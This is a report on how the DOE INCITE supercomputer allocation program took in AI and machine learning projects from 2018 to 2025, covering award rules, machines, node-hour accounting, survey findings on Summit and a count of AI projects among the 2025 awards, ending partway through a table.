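# AI and machine learning in DOE INCITE supercomputer awards, 2018–2025

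## What is INCITE, and what does an award consist of?

The Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) program gives researchers large amounts of time on the fastest supercomputers that the US Department of Energy (DOE) opens to outside scientists. It started with three projects in 2004 and chose 75 for 2026. The machines are at two national laboratories, Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) run them.

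Researchers have traditionally used these machines for simulation. They write down equations or physical rules for a system, such as a star or a jet engine, and the computer works out how the system behaves. Machine learning starts from data instead. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. INCITE now supports both. Its 2026 award list, a yearly set of fact sheets with each project's title, leader, allocation and summary, includes a Harvard project that will simulate the large-scale structure of the universe with 35 trillion particles (INCITE, 2026). It also includes a project led from Sorbonne University that will train a foundation model (a large model that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) to predict how drugs bind to RNA. The training data will come from quantum simulations on the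 same supercomputer, so a single project can involve both simulation and machine learning.

### Computer time, but no money

An award consists of computer time, data storage and help from the centers' staff. Teams have to pay for salaries and other research costs from other sources. DOE's Advanced Scientific Computing Research office (ASCR) told applicants for 2009 that an award covered computer time and data storage "only", and INCITE still expects teams to have all their funding in place when they apply. In slides for prospective applicants, Bykov (2025, *OLCF User Meeting*) valued the average award at the equivalent of several million dollars.

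INCITE awards computing time in node-hours. A node-hour is the use of one node, a single server within the supercomputer, for one hour. In its *Overview and Policies*, INCITE (2024) expected to give most projects between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each of its two largest machines in 2026. A million node-hours would keep about 114 nodes running continuously for a year. Few teams spread their hours out this way, because INCITE wants projects that cannot run on smaller computers, and applicants normally have to show that their software can use 20% or more of a machine at once. According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, its awards are often 100 times larger than those of more widely available programs.

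Each project also gets a consultant from the center's staff, usually someone with a doctorate, who looks after four or five projects and gives scientific as well as technical help.

Researchers from any country may apply, whether they work at a university, a government laboratory or a company. DOE funding does not make a team eligible or count in its favor. Companies may keep their results proprietary if they pay the full cost of the computing time. In practice, the awards go mostly to American academic and government institutions. In Bykov's breakdown of the 2025 projects, academia had 48%, government 37%, industry 7.4% and foreign institutions 4.9%, with nonprofits making up the rest.

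### Three programs share the machines

INCITE allocates up to 60% of the available time on the leadership machines. Another 30% goes through the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which DOE's Office of Science manages and directs toward the department's mission. The directors of the two centers allocate the last 10% through the Director's Discretionary program and take requests all year. Many teams use discretionary time to adapt and test their software before they apply to INCITE. *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) gives the same 60/30/10 split for Argonne.

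These shares have changed. OLCF offered INCITE applicants only half of the time on each machine in its *2019 INCITE Call for Proposals Webinar*, then returned to "up to 60%" in its call for 2020. ALCC's share is also a range, 10% to 30% of each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

Because of this split, INCITE's award lists cover the largest part of the work on these computers but can miss some AI projects. A team that wants to train a model can also apply to the other two programs, and Argonne has since added one specifically for AI, ALCF's *AI Program for EXploration (APEX)*. APEX offers computing time, staff collaborators, and a postdoctoral researcher funded by the center, which is more than INCITE offers.

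### A proposal's year

INCITE issues one call for proposals a year, in April. For 2027 awards, it accepted them from April 8 to June 15, 2026. A team submits a narrative of up to 15 pages, a table of milestones with the node-hours each one needs, and measurements of how well its software runs as the number of nodes grows.

Each proposal then goes through a technical assessment and a peer review. In the technical assessment, computing experts, including at least one from each center, study those measurements and judge whether the team is ready to use the machine efficiently. A good technical result is not enough to win an award. A team that is not ready may get a small discretionary allocation to prepare for another attempt. The peer review carries more weight. INCITE assigns each proposal to one primary and two secondary reviewers on a panel for its scientific field (AI proposals may also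 go to a separate data and AI panel). The panel then meets to rate and rank its proposals, giving the most weight to potential impact.

The awards committee then combines the results. Its members are the two centers' directors and directors of science, the INCITE manager and other senior managers. They work from the panels' rankings and often cut the hours a team asked for so that more projects fit. Historically, only the top quarter to third of new proposals have succeeded, although the rate for 2025 was 41%. Since 2022, the program has also set aside 10% of its time for an early career track, open to researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have not led an INCITE project before.

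Teams hear the outcome in the autumn and start in January. INCITE allocates all of its time at once. During the year, the centers may take hours away from a project that is far behind in using them, and a team that has used up its award can keep submitting jobs at lower priority. The award lists record the hours allocated at the start of the year, not the hours projects used.

An award can run for up to three years, but the team must apply for renewal each year and show that it has met its milestones. INCITE has turned down renewals in the past, often because a project had changed its scope or made too little progress. For 2025, by Bykov's figures, it approved all 36 renewal requests and 45 of the 110 new proposals, so 36 of that year's 81 projects had first been selected in an earlier year. A three-year project that reviewers chose in 2022 would still have been on the 2025 list. If INCITE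 starts to favor different kinds of projects, the change will therefore appear first among the new awards and only gradually across the full list.

### The machines

INCITE projects have run on seven supercomputers since 2018, and the type of processor in each matters for AI. Some use only central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips with a modest number of versatile cores. Others also have graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once.

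The two oldest machines were Mira at Argonne, which had only CPUs, and Titan at Oak Ridge, which had both CPUs and GPUs. INCITE last allocated time on them in 2019. Mira had a peak speed of 10 petaflops and Titan 27, where one petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. Argonne's Theta, at about 12 petaflops, also started with only CPUs, but Argonne had added some NVIDIA GPUs by the time of the 2022 awards, according to OLCF's announcement of those awards. INCITE allocated time on Theta until 2023.

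Summit, a 200-petaflop machine at Oak Ridge that drew most of its speed from NVIDIA GPUs, opened to INCITE users in January 2019, according to OLCF's *INCITE grants awarded to 62 computational research projects* (2018). It stayed in the program until 2023. Polaris, a 44-petaflop Argonne system with NVIDIA GPUs, joined in 2022. Two exascale machines, which can exceed 1,000 petaflops, followed. OLCF's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 56 projects* (2022) included the first awards on Oak Ridge's Frontier, which uses AMD GPUs. The 2024 awards (INCITE, 2023) were the first to include Argonne's Aurora, which uses Intel GPUs. The 2027 call no longer includes Polaris, leaving Frontier and Aurora.

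In 2019, then, two of INCITE's four machines had GPUs. Since 2024 all of them have.

GPUs suit neural networks because training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is a separate sum, so thousands of arithmetic units can work at the same time. Neural networks can also be trained with much less precise numbers than scientific simulations commonly use. Simulations often store each number in 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps and spoil the answer. Training a neural network adjusts each value many times using small random samples of data, and the rounding error is usually minor next to that randomness. A 16-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 64-bit one and a quarter of the time to move, and the circuits that multiply 16-bit numbers are smaller, so chip designers can fit in many more of them. INCITE's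 current call lists "mixed/reduced precision accelerator hardware" among the needs that can justify an award.

The move to GPU machines made large-scale AI work practical within INCITE. Simulations also benefit from GPUs once developers have rewritten the code, so the fact that a project runs on Frontier or Aurora does not show whether it uses AI.

### Why node-hours do not add up across machines

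A node-hour is one hour's use of one server, regardless of how powerful the server is. A 2019 award gave Ron Dror of Stanford University 4,540,000 node-hours on Titan and 400,000 on Summit to study drug receptors. Titan had a peak speed of 27 petaflops across nearly 19,000 nodes, or about 1.4 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) per node. Summit had a peak of 200 petaflops across about 4,600 nodes, or some 43 teraflops per node. Summit therefore supplied 8% of the award's node-hours but nearly three quarters of its peak computing capacity.

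Ranking awards by node-hours is misleading in the same way. Aleksandr Obabko of Argonne got 17,700,000 node-hours on Mira that year to simulate nuclear reactors, and Alexander Tchekhovskoy of Northwestern University got 850,000 on Summit to study neutron stars and black holes. Obabko's award was about twenty times larger in node-hours, but the whole of Mira had a twentieth of Summit's speed.

Converting allocations into peak arithmetic, as in the Dror example, gives only a rough comparison between machines. Real programs reach different fractions of the peak on different machines, and the conversion rate also depends on the precision of the numbers, so a rate that works for 64-bit simulations may be quite wrong for neural networks. It is safer to report each machine separately, as Bykov does, with hours "native to each resource". INCITE does not always do this. For example, INCITE (2025)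 reported that applicants for 2026 had asked for more than 141 million node-hours "across all three systems", a total that combines three different units.

Older figures use another unit, the core-hour, which is the use of one processor core for one hour. Each of Theta's nodes had 64 CPU cores, so a node-hour there equaled 64 core-hours. DOE announced the 2018 awards as 5.95 billion core-hours for 55 projects, and from 2019 the announcements gave awards in node-hours. The 2018 figure therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the 38 million node-hours that INCITE awarded on Frontier for 2025. OLCF's *In its 15th year INCITE advances open science with supercomputer grants* (2019) includes a warning that core-hours represent "far less computational power" than node-hours.

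### Projects per year

Counting projects avoids the problem of units but gives small and huge awards equal weight. The totals below come from DOE's or INCITE's announcements of each year's awards, including INCITE's announcement for 2021 and INCITE (2024) for 2025.

| Award year | Projects | Machines | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 55 | Mira, Titan, Theta | DOE |
| 2019 | 62 | Mira, Titan, Theta, Summit | OLCF |
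| 2020 | 47 | Theta, Summit | OLCF |
| 2021 | 51 | Theta, Summit | INCITE |
| 2022 | 51 | Theta, Summit, Polaris | OLCF |
| 2023 | 56 | Theta, Summit, Polaris, Frontier | OLCF |
| 2024 | 75 | Polaris, Frontier, Aurora | INCITE |
| 2025 | 81 | Polaris, Frontier, Aurora | INCITE |
| 2026 | 75 | Polaris, Frontier, Aurora | INCITE |

The number of awards was lowest, at 47, in the year after Mira and Titan left the program, and rose sharply when Aurora arrived. Awards increased from 51 for 2022 to 75 for 2024 while proposals fell from 121 to 108, so demand doesn't explain the rise. It probably happened because the new machines gave the committee more computing time to award. So a larger number of AI projects in 2024 than in 2022 would not by itself show that AI's share of the program had grown.

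Adding up the projects listed for each machine overstates the number of awards, because many projects hold time on more than one. For 2025, the lists show 55 projects on Frontier, 34 on Aurora and 20 on Polaris, a total of 109, but INCITE chose only 81 projects. The award lists and the announcements can also differ on details. When INCITE announced the 2026 awards, it named Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals as the recipient of the 1.3 million Aurora node-hours for the RNA drug model, but the award list shows Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University as the project's leader.

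## How did the calls and review rules change to take in AI?

INCITE began explicitly inviting machine learning projects in April 2018, when it called for proposals for 2019. A year earlier, it had asked only for "computationally intensive research campaigns". That phrase appears in two short ALCF notices, *U.S. Department of Energy's INCITE program seeks advanced computational research proposals* (2017) and *2018 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (2017). Neither mentions data science, machine learning or AI, though the full call may have contained more. In both notices, INCITE also welcomed proposals from computer science, so a machine learning team could probably have applied.

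### From "in addition to" to an ordinary kind of project

The 2019 call was open to data science and machine learning projects "in addition to seeking traditional simulation-based projects", according to ALCF's *U.S. Department of Energy's INCITE Program Seeks Advanced Computational Research Proposals* (2018). Its examples of machine learning were deep learning, neural networks, pattern discovery, and "reduced models", which are simplified versions of more complex models. INCITE also encouraged "crosscutting" proposals that combined simulation, data and learning.

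This wording appears almost unchanged in OLCF's *Projects to Advance Science and Engineering at U.S. Leadership Computing Facilities* (2019), on the call for 2020, and in Hall's *U.S. Department of Energy's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2022* (2021), and OLCF (2022) used it again for 2023. OLCF's *U.S. DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2025* (2024) still opened the passage with "in addition to", but also invited "projects with complicated workflows". That phrase was not in the announcement for 2023, so it was added in the call for either 2024 or 2025. A workflow is a chain of linked computing jobs. In one common kind, simulations produce data, a neural network trains on the data, and the trained network helps choose which simulations to run next.

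OLCF's *U.S. Department of Energy's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2026* (2025) dropped the phrase "in addition to" and listed AI with modeling, simulation and data analytics as fields in which teams could apply.

INCITE's description of its program already treated AI as ordinary in 2020, when ALCF's *INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (2020) named AI campaigns beside modeling and simulation. The call for 2027 opens with nearly the same sentence, and the main difference is that it also mentions "time-sensitive" projects. Further down, the call keeps the older wording, in which INCITE welcomes AI applications "in addition to scientific modeling and simulation campaigns". *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) introduces AI projects to applicants in much the same way. Both wordings have been in use since at least 2020, so the only clear break is between the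 notices of 2017 and 2018.

### What INCITE counts as a data or AI project

INCITE groups data and AI projects into one broad category. In its FAQ for applicants, it defines these as projects with "strong aspects" of large-scale data processing, machine learning, or both. The suggested topics include deep learning, pattern recognition, graph analytics, statistical methods, real-time data analysis and uncertainty quantification (working out how far a result could be wrong). A team can develop new methods or apply existing ones to a scientific problem, and it can use machine learning to steer a simulation.

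A project could therefore belong to this category without training a neural network, so a count of "data and AI" proposals is likely to be higher than a count of AI proposals alone.

### Scientific merit still decides

INCITE's rule that readiness alone cannot win an award predates its invitation to machine learning. INCITE (2012) told applicants this and added that it gave its two reviews no percentage weights. The rules for 2026 repeat both points almost word for word, and the call for 2027 still names potential impact as the "predominant determinant".

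AI proposals face the same questions about merit as any others. In its peer-review questionnaire for 2027, INCITE (2026) asks how important the problem is, how the work compares with other research in its field, whether the methods are likely to give valid conclusions, and whether the team is qualified. No question is about AI. The closest, on whether the project uses the most appropriate algorithms and computer science methods, could count for or against a neural network. Some of the form is still written for applicants who run simulations. A "Good" rating, the third of four grades, describes applicants who need to keep scaling "their simulations".

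INCITE can also send a proposal to its Data and AI panel "when appropriate", presumably because a panel of chemists may not be well placed to judge a plan for training a neural network. The Data and AI panel was at work by 2019, when it reviewed 11% of proposals, according to *2021 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Knight, Hill and Bykov, 2020). INCITE received 97 new proposals for 2020 awards, so 11% would be about 11 of them. The panel may have started in 2018, with the first call to invite machine learning.

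The 11% measures how much work went to the panel, not the share of proposals that used AI. Some of those proposals may have been about data analysis, and simulation proposals that used a little machine learning may not have gone to the panel. In their statistics for the 47 awards for 2020, Knight and colleagues mention a single "AI methodology proposal". This suggests that very few winning teams aimed mainly to develop AI methods, but it doesn't show how many used AI as a tool. Neither Bykov nor Berrill and colleagues gave a newer figure for the panel.

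### Showing that a project needs the machine

In the technical assessment, an AI team must meet INCITE's usual requirement to use at least 20% of a machine at once. On Frontier, which has 9,856 nodes with four GPUs each, that means about 1,970 nodes, or nearly 7,900 GPUs.

INCITE's technical questionnaire for 2027 lets reviewers justify a project on grounds other than the 20% threshold, including "data-intensive computing or other nontraditional use models" and a need for particular hardware, such as large memory or GPUs (INCITE, 2026). A team can also reach 20% with many smaller runs at once, which matters for AI because researchers often train many versions of a network to find the best settings. INCITE accepts a collection of runs like this if the total work is so large that it would take unacceptably long elsewhere and the team has software to manage it, but it does not accept small jobs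 bundled together just to meet the threshold.

INCITE suggests that teams requesting less than 20% of a machine's average award may be better off in another program, unless they make a strong case for leadership computing. The average award on Frontier for 2026 was 827,000 node-hours, so the advice would apply to requests below about 165,000.

Reviewers then grade readiness on a five-step scale. A "Ready" team can start computing efficiently at once, a "Mostly Ready" team within a month, and an "Approaching Ready" team in less than three months. Teams given the fourth grade need at least six months, and those given the fifth either do not need INCITE's machines or cannot use them efficiently.

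### How the scaling tests differ

For a simulation, the scaling measurements in a proposal mainly measure speed. A program that simulates air flowing over a wing, for example, divides the air into cells and shares them among the nodes. In a strong scaling test, the team keeps the number of cells fixed and adds nodes. Ideally, four times as many nodes finish each step in a quarter of the time. In a weak scaling test, the team adds cells and nodes in the same proportion, and the time per step should stay about the same. Real programs run slower than this in both tests because nodes spend time exchanging data. But sharing the same cells among more nodes has almost no effect on the answer.

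Adding nodes can change the result of training a neural network. In a common arrangement, each node holds a copy of the network and processes its own batch of training examples, or samples. The nodes then combine their results and update every copy. Berrill and colleagues suggest that AI teams plot samples per second against the number of nodes. Suppose that 500 nodes process 10,000 samples a second and 2,000 nodes process 36,000, which is 90% of the ideal fourfold gain. Each update now uses four times as many samples, so the network gets fewer updates from the same amount of data. If it needs twice as many samples to reach the same accuracy, training is only 1.8 times as fast.

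How much of the gain a team loses depends partly on its hyperparameters, the settings it chooses before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. AI teams therefore have to show how hyperparameters affect convergence (how training settles on a good result) as the number of nodes grows, and discuss what this means for the science. A plot of samples per second alone would not show the problem in the example.

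### Training data and validation

An AI proposal must also cover the project from start to finish, including what training data the team needs, where the data will come from, and how the team will choose and validate a model. If the trained model will become part of a simulation, the proposal must cover that step too. The team must list its machine learning frameworks, databases and other software, and show that they run efficiently on the machine.

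For example, a team might want to train a surrogate model, a machine-learned approximation used in place of a full simulation. The team would need to say whether the simulations for the training data already exist or whether it will use part of its award to run them. It would also need a way to check the surrogate, perhaps against simulations kept out of the training data. These plans affect how many node-hours the team should request, since generating the data can be a large computing job.

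Berrill and colleagues told applicants that the centers cannot hold personally identifiable information, which would exclude medical records that still identify patients.

### Allowances for AI teams

INCITE makes some allowances for AI when it judges readiness. According to its FAQ, data and AI projects should still use a significant fraction of the machine, but they may have a "different usage profile" across processors, memory, network and disks. For instance, a training program may spend more of its time reading data from disk than a simulation does. Reviewers also consider the "limited history but dramatic growth" of AI applications at this scale and their potential impact. INCITE expects such projects to have unusual requirements and encourages the teams to work closely with the centers.

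This concession helps new types of applications, which have fewer past runs to cite. But according to the FAQ, a team must still provide performance data that support the proposed scale and show that it has optimized its software for the machine.

INCITE also encourages applicants to indicate on the submission site whether their work has "a substantial learning or artificial intelligence component". The current FAQ lists this as new, but Berrill and colleagues did not include it among the changes for 2027, so the question may date from an earlier call. The answers could eventually provide an official count of AI projects. INCITE's statistics for 2026 awards break down the time by machine and give separate figures for early career researchers, but they do not break it down by method.

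The removal of Polaris from the 2027 call may make things harder for some AI teams. For 2026, INCITE had named it a "preferred resource" for projects with large time-sensitive or data-integration components. Only 15 of the 75 projects for 2026 were awarded time on Polaris, but applicants asked for about 2.8 times the hours available, compared with 2.2 times on Frontier and 1.8 times on Aurora. Polaris was also the last INCITE machine with NVIDIA GPUs, so teams whose software runs only on those will have to adapt it. INCITE still accepts measurements from NVIDIA's A100 GPU in support of a request for Aurora. It also asks on its new application form whether a project needs streaming, real-time or on-demand computing, which suggests that it expects some of this work to move to the two larger machines.

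### Does INCITE prefer AI projects?

INCITE encourages AI proposals, but its published rules do not give them priority. None of the calls, policies or questionnaires reserves a share of computing time for AI or sets a separate merit standard for AI proposals. By contrast, INCITE reserves time for early career proposals, and its management committee considers them separately. Early career projects received 16% of the computing time for 2026.

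The allowance for AI's limited history is the closest thing to a preference, but it applies only to readiness. It could save a highly ranked AI proposal that reviewers might otherwise have judged too untested, but not one that the science panel had ranked low. The effect of the Data and AI panel is harder to predict, because its members may understand AI projects better than other reviewers would but may also spot weak ones more quickly. INCITE does not explain in its slides how the awards committee combines this panel's opinion with the science panel's.

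The awards committee and DOE can also use judgment outside the written criteria. The committee considers the panels' rankings along with "additional considerations". Berrill and colleagues added that all projects are subject to DOE approval, a condition missing from Bykov's slides of August 2025. Either step could favor AI, although no published rule requires the committee or DOE to do so.

The change in wording is weak evidence about the awards themselves, because an invitation may attract new kinds of proposals or just acknowledge work that teams were already doing. The instructions to AI applicants hardly changed between 2020 and 2026, and the slides from both years give the same advice on samples per second and hyperparameters. If AI's share of the awards grew over that period, changes to these instructions were probably not the cause. More likely causes are what teams proposed, how reviewers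 ranked the proposals, and what the new machines could do.

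## How many projects used AI from 2019 to 2022, and for what?

By early 2022, about 31% of the INCITE projects on Summit were actively using AI, up from 20% in 2019. These figures come from *Learning to Scale the Summit* (Joubert, Messer and colleagues, 2022), a survey for which seven Oak Ridge staff members read the teams' proposals. Across Summit, machine learning was usually one component of a larger simulation or workflow.

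### Which projects the survey covers

The survey covers 662 project-years on Summit, counting a three-year project as three project-years. INCITE accounts for 147 of these, from 2019 to 2022. The Director's Discretionary program accounts for 352 and ALCC for 72. Another 62 come from the Exascale Computing Project, a DOE effort to prepare software for exascale machines, and 12 from a consortium for COVID-19 research. The other 17 are finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for achievements in high-performance computing.

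INCITE announced 211 awards for those four years, so the survey includes about 70% of them. It leaves out projects that ran only at Argonne and any that had time only on Titan in 2019. For 2020, OLCF counted 39 projects on Summit and 14 on Theta, with six on both, so eight of that year's 47 projects ran only at Argonne. Theta had about a seventeenth of Summit's peak speed, so those eight made up little of the program's computing, but including them could change the percentage of projects that used AI.

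INCITE and ALCC proposals typically had about ten pages of narrative, while discretionary proposals had about one page. Joubert and colleagues sometimes also consulted publications or center staff who worked with the project team.

### What counted as using AI

Joubert and colleagues gave each project one of three labels for each year:

- "Active" means that the team used AI in that project year.
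- "Inactive" covers teams that had used AI in an earlier year, planned to use it or were exploring the idea, and teams with a closely linked companion project that used it.
- "None" means that the team showed no serious interest in AI.

A project counted only if its team had deliberately chosen to use AI and had said so. This rule excludes, for example, a project whose program calls a standard math library that the vendor tuned with machine learning. It also excludes a project that runs molecular simulations with machine-learned forces from a software library, if the team doesn't know where the forces came from or using them has become routine in the field.

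Without a rule like this, almost any project might count as AI. But under the rule, a technique can stop counting once it becomes ordinary, so a repeat of the survey today might miss some uses that were novel in 2019. The count also depends on what teams chose to mention, and they had a reason to mention machine learning because INCITE had been inviting proposals that used it since 2018.

The published percentages are shares of projects, not of node-hours. Joubert and colleagues did not try to measure the computing time used for AI. They point out that such a measure could understate the role of a machine learning method that needs little computing itself but greatly shortens a simulation.

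### Growth from 2019 to 2022

In late 2018, Jack Wells, OLCF's director of science, described combining simulation with AI as "so early", according to The Next Platform's *Opening The Aperture On The World With Summit*. He gave the example of an INCITE genomics project, led by Dan Jacobson of Oak Ridge, that combined machine learning, data analytics and molecular simulation.

Joubert and colleagues describe the growth of AI use in INCITE from 20% in 2019 as steady, but their text gives no percentages for 2020 or 2021. Summit averaged about 37 INCITE projects a year, so an increase from 20% to 31% would be a rise from about seven projects to about eleven, which a handful of new awards could explain.

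With 31% of INCITE projects active and 28% inactive, the remaining 41% had no serious interest in AI. The paper's conclusion gives this share as "the other 1/3", which may be a slip or very loose rounding. Joubert and colleagues could not tell whether these teams had no need for AI or lacked the expertise or resources to use it.

Across all programs, not just INCITE, the paper reports that one third of projects actively used AI over Summit's lifetime and another 8% used it indirectly. More than half of the project-years behind these figures come from the discretionary program, which had many AI projects every year. The COVID-19 projects used AI heavily, while those in the Exascale Computing Project used it less because they had set their goals early. The indirect share is much lower than INCITE's 28%, possibly because a one-page discretionary proposal has little room for future plans.

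### What teams used AI for

Joubert and colleagues sorted the projects by their most prominent use of AI. For this part of the survey, they combined INCITE with ALCC and the Exascale Computing Project. They counted both active projects and inactive ones, whose teams had used AI in the past or hoped to use it. Submodels were the most common use. Together with surrogate models, machine-learned forces between atoms, classification and analysis, they made up more than three quarters of the total.

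**Submodels.** A submodel replaces one part of a simulation with a machine-learned approximation. In a climate simulation, a neural network can calculate how radiation passes through the atmosphere while conventional code calculates the winds. Submodels can also approximate turbulence, since simulating every small eddy often takes too much computing power. More recently, a team led from the University of Colorado Boulder has combined large simulations with machine learning on Aurora to improve turbulence models for aircraft design, according to ALCF.

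**Surrogate models** stand in for a whole simulation. One INCITE team, led by the physicist C.S. Chang, built one for fusion research. In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device, exhaust heat lands on a narrow strip of the wall, and a wider strip spreads the heat and reduces the damage. Chang's simulations matched experiments on existing tokamaks but predicted a much wider strip for ITER, the large reactor under construction in France. According to OLCF's *Scientists use supercomputers to study reliable fusion reactor design operation* (2021), the team checked its code on Summit against new experimental data. The results agreed again, so Chang suspected that the usual formula for the strip's width lacked a variable. A machine learning program then produced a new formula from experimental and simulation data. Researchers can use this formula, which Chang calls a "simple surrogate model",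 to calculate the width without another enormous simulation. Chang also reports that experiments on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego have since confirmed that turbulence can widen the strip. This supports the physics behind the formula, but researchers can only test the prediction for ITER on ITER itself.

**Learned forces between atoms.** Molecular dynamics simulations move atoms in tiny steps and recalculate the forces on them at each step. Quantum calculations of these forces are accurate but very slow. A neural network trained on a limited set of quantum results can estimate the forces much faster. Jia and colleagues used this approach to simulate water and copper systems of up to 100 million atoms on 4,560 of Summit's nodes, and won the 2020 Gordon Bell Prize. Learned forces are a kind of submodel, but Joubert and colleagues report them separately.

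**Classification** projects are mostly machine learning, with little or no simulation. Kurth and colleagues trained neural networks to find extreme weather in images from climate simulations. They used 4,560 nodes and achieved 90.7% of the ideal speedup.

In **analysis**, a scientist runs a conventional simulation, then uses machine learning to interpret the output. For example, a scientist can use a graph neural network, which works on networks of linked points such as bonded atoms, to look for patterns in the results of a molecular simulation.

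**Steering.** Machine learning can also guide a simulation in progress. Casalino and colleagues simulated the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus and used a neural network to help choose which of the protein's shapes to explore further. Without this guidance, a simulation can spend most of its time on shapes that researchers have already seen.

Joubert and colleagues expected steering to become more common, along with loops in which a simulation and a learned model repeatedly improve each other. A team at Oak Ridge built such a loop for metal alloys. It trained a model on computationally demanding quantum calculations, used the model to simulate how the atoms arrange themselves at different temperatures, and refined the model with information from those simulations. *HPC and AI Together for Science Campaigns* (Brewer, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) presents similar work on an alloy of molybdenum,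 niobium, tantalum and tungsten.

Most of the AI in the survey was neural networks, including deep learning. Some teams used simpler methods, such as decision trees or regression.

### AI at the scale of the whole machine

Most of these uses were in projects this reference calls AI-assisted, which are mainly simulation but use machine learning or produce data for it. Joubert and colleagues also looked for AI-centered work, in which training or running the model is the main computing job, and found several examples that used most of Summit. Laanait and colleagues trained a network on 4,600 nodes to reconstruct the arrangement of electrons in a material from microscope images. Blanchard and colleagues trained a language model on descriptions of chemical compounds to help find drugs for COVID-19. On 4,032 nodes, they achieved 68% of the ideal speedup, or 83% excluding the time spent reading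 and writing data.

That gap reflects a wider problem with storage. Joubert and colleagues estimated that training a standard image-recognition network on all of Summit would require reading 20 terabytes a second, while the shared file system could supply only 2.5. The combined speed of the drives inside the nodes was high enough, but teams had to copy their data onto them at the start of each job.

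Ten of the 17 Gordon Bell finalists on Summit used AI, including all four in 2021. The prize rewards exceptional computing, so its finalists don't represent typical projects. But they show that AI could use an entire leadership-class supercomputer several years before Frontier and Aurora entered the program.

### Differences between scientific fields

Biology, computer science and materials science used AI most. Biologists applied it to drug discovery, genomics and COVID-19, and many of the computer science projects were about machine learning itself. Materials scientists often used machine learning to model the forces between atoms, but Joubert and colleagues write that most of the large materials calculations on Summit still used traditional simulation, with minimal AI.

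Engineering, Earth science and fusion also had many active projects, but they stood out for how many inactive ones they had. Many of the teams with inactive projects were still checking whether their learned models were reliable. Submodels were especially common in engineering and also appeared in Earth science, because both fields often divide space into a grid and have to approximate whatever is too small for the grid to capture. Biology had no submodels apart from learned forces, because its simulations generally don't use grids.

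These differences are only suggestive, because each combination of field and use contains few projects and some projects could belong to more than one field. For instance, some chemistry projects appear under biology or materials.

### Why scientists were cautious

Accuracy was the main concern. Mathematicians can prove how large the error might be for many conventional methods, but they can rarely give a guarantee for machine learning that is useful in practice. One INCITE project leader wrote that the field "remains dogged by a lack of firm theoretical underpinning".

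The risk is greatest when scientists apply a model to conditions missing from its training data. A network trained on the forces in solid copper might give poor results once the copper melts. Scientists often run simulations to explore unfamiliar conditions, so they cannot always collect suitable training data in advance.

A learned model can also break physical laws. For example, a neural network in a climate simulation could add a tiny amount of energy at each step, and over many thousands of steps the error could build up until the simulated climate drifts or the program crashes. Researchers can reduce this risk by penalizing violations during training or correcting the output afterwards, and some can design the network so that it cannot break a particular rule. Jia and colleagues did this for the symmetries in their atomic forces, such as the rule that rotating a whole molecule does not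 change its energy.

Some project leaders wanted explanations as well as predictions. One wrote that AI had "not yet been a tool for knowledge distillation", because scientists could see its results but not the reasons for them. Without the reasons, a researcher may have little idea what to study next, even if the result is correct.

Joubert and colleagues do not treat these doubts as decisive. They note that some complex conventional simulations also lack guarantees of accuracy, yet scientists run them reliably and can verify the results. The need for a guarantee also depends on the task. If a neural network identifies a drug candidate, researchers can test it with a detailed simulation or in a laboratory, and they lose only some time if it fails. A climate projection for the end of the century is much harder to check. This may partly explain why biologists adopted AI quickly while many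 teams in engineering and Earth science were still validating their models.

### Later counts

No one appears to have repeated the survey on Frontier or Aurora. Brewer and colleagues were still citing it in April 2023. The allocations chapter of *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) divides Frontier's time by program but not by method. *AI-coupled HPC Workflow Applications, Middleware and Performance* (2024) uses published examples to sort combinations of AI and simulation into six patterns, but it does not count projects.

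Studies of other groups of researchers give very different percentages. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) covers more than 200,000 papers from around the world that acknowledged using high-performance computing, and about 16% of those from 2024 used AI methods. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) reports that AI was involved in more than half of the requests to ACCESS, a U.S. National Science Foundation program that allocates computing time. Because these percentages describe finished papers and requests to a different program, neither can substitute for a newer INCITE figure.

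## What do the award lists show about AI projects and their node-hours?

In 2025, eight of INCITE's 81 projects used their computing time mainly to train or run AI models. Another 15 combined machine learning with simulation or planned to train machine-learning models on their results. The first eight received 4.3% of the program's node-hours on Frontier, 11.6% on Aurora and 23.1% on Polaris. All 23 together received 18.1%, 27.3% and 37.3%, respectively.

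These figures are this report's own count from the fact sheets in the U.S. Department of Energy's *2025 INCITE Awards*. No official figure for AI's share of INCITE appears to exist after 2022, when the survey by Joubert and colleagues ended. Neither Bykov's statistics for 2025 nor OLCF's assessment report for 2024 separates AI from simulation.

### The counting rule

A project counts as an AI project if its title or summary mentions AI, machine learning, deep learning, neural networks or a particular AI system, and connects it to the project's own work. It is AI-centered only if the summary indicates that training or running AI models is the main computing job. Doubtful cases go into the AI-assisted group, so the low figure is conservative.

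The fact sheets do not divide a project's hours among its tasks, so each project's whole allocation goes into one group. The high figure therefore includes much ordinary simulation. Actual machine-learning use could still exceed that figure, because some teams use machine learning without mentioning it in a short summary.

The table shows how the 2025 result changes as the rule loosens. Percentages are shares of the totals Bykov gives: 38,275,000 node-hours on Frontier, 22,640,000 on Aurora and 2,600,000 on Polaris.

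| Projects included | Number | Frontier | Aurora | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-centered only (low figure) | 8 | 1,659,000 (4.3%) | 2,620,000 (11.6%) | 600,000 (23.1%) |
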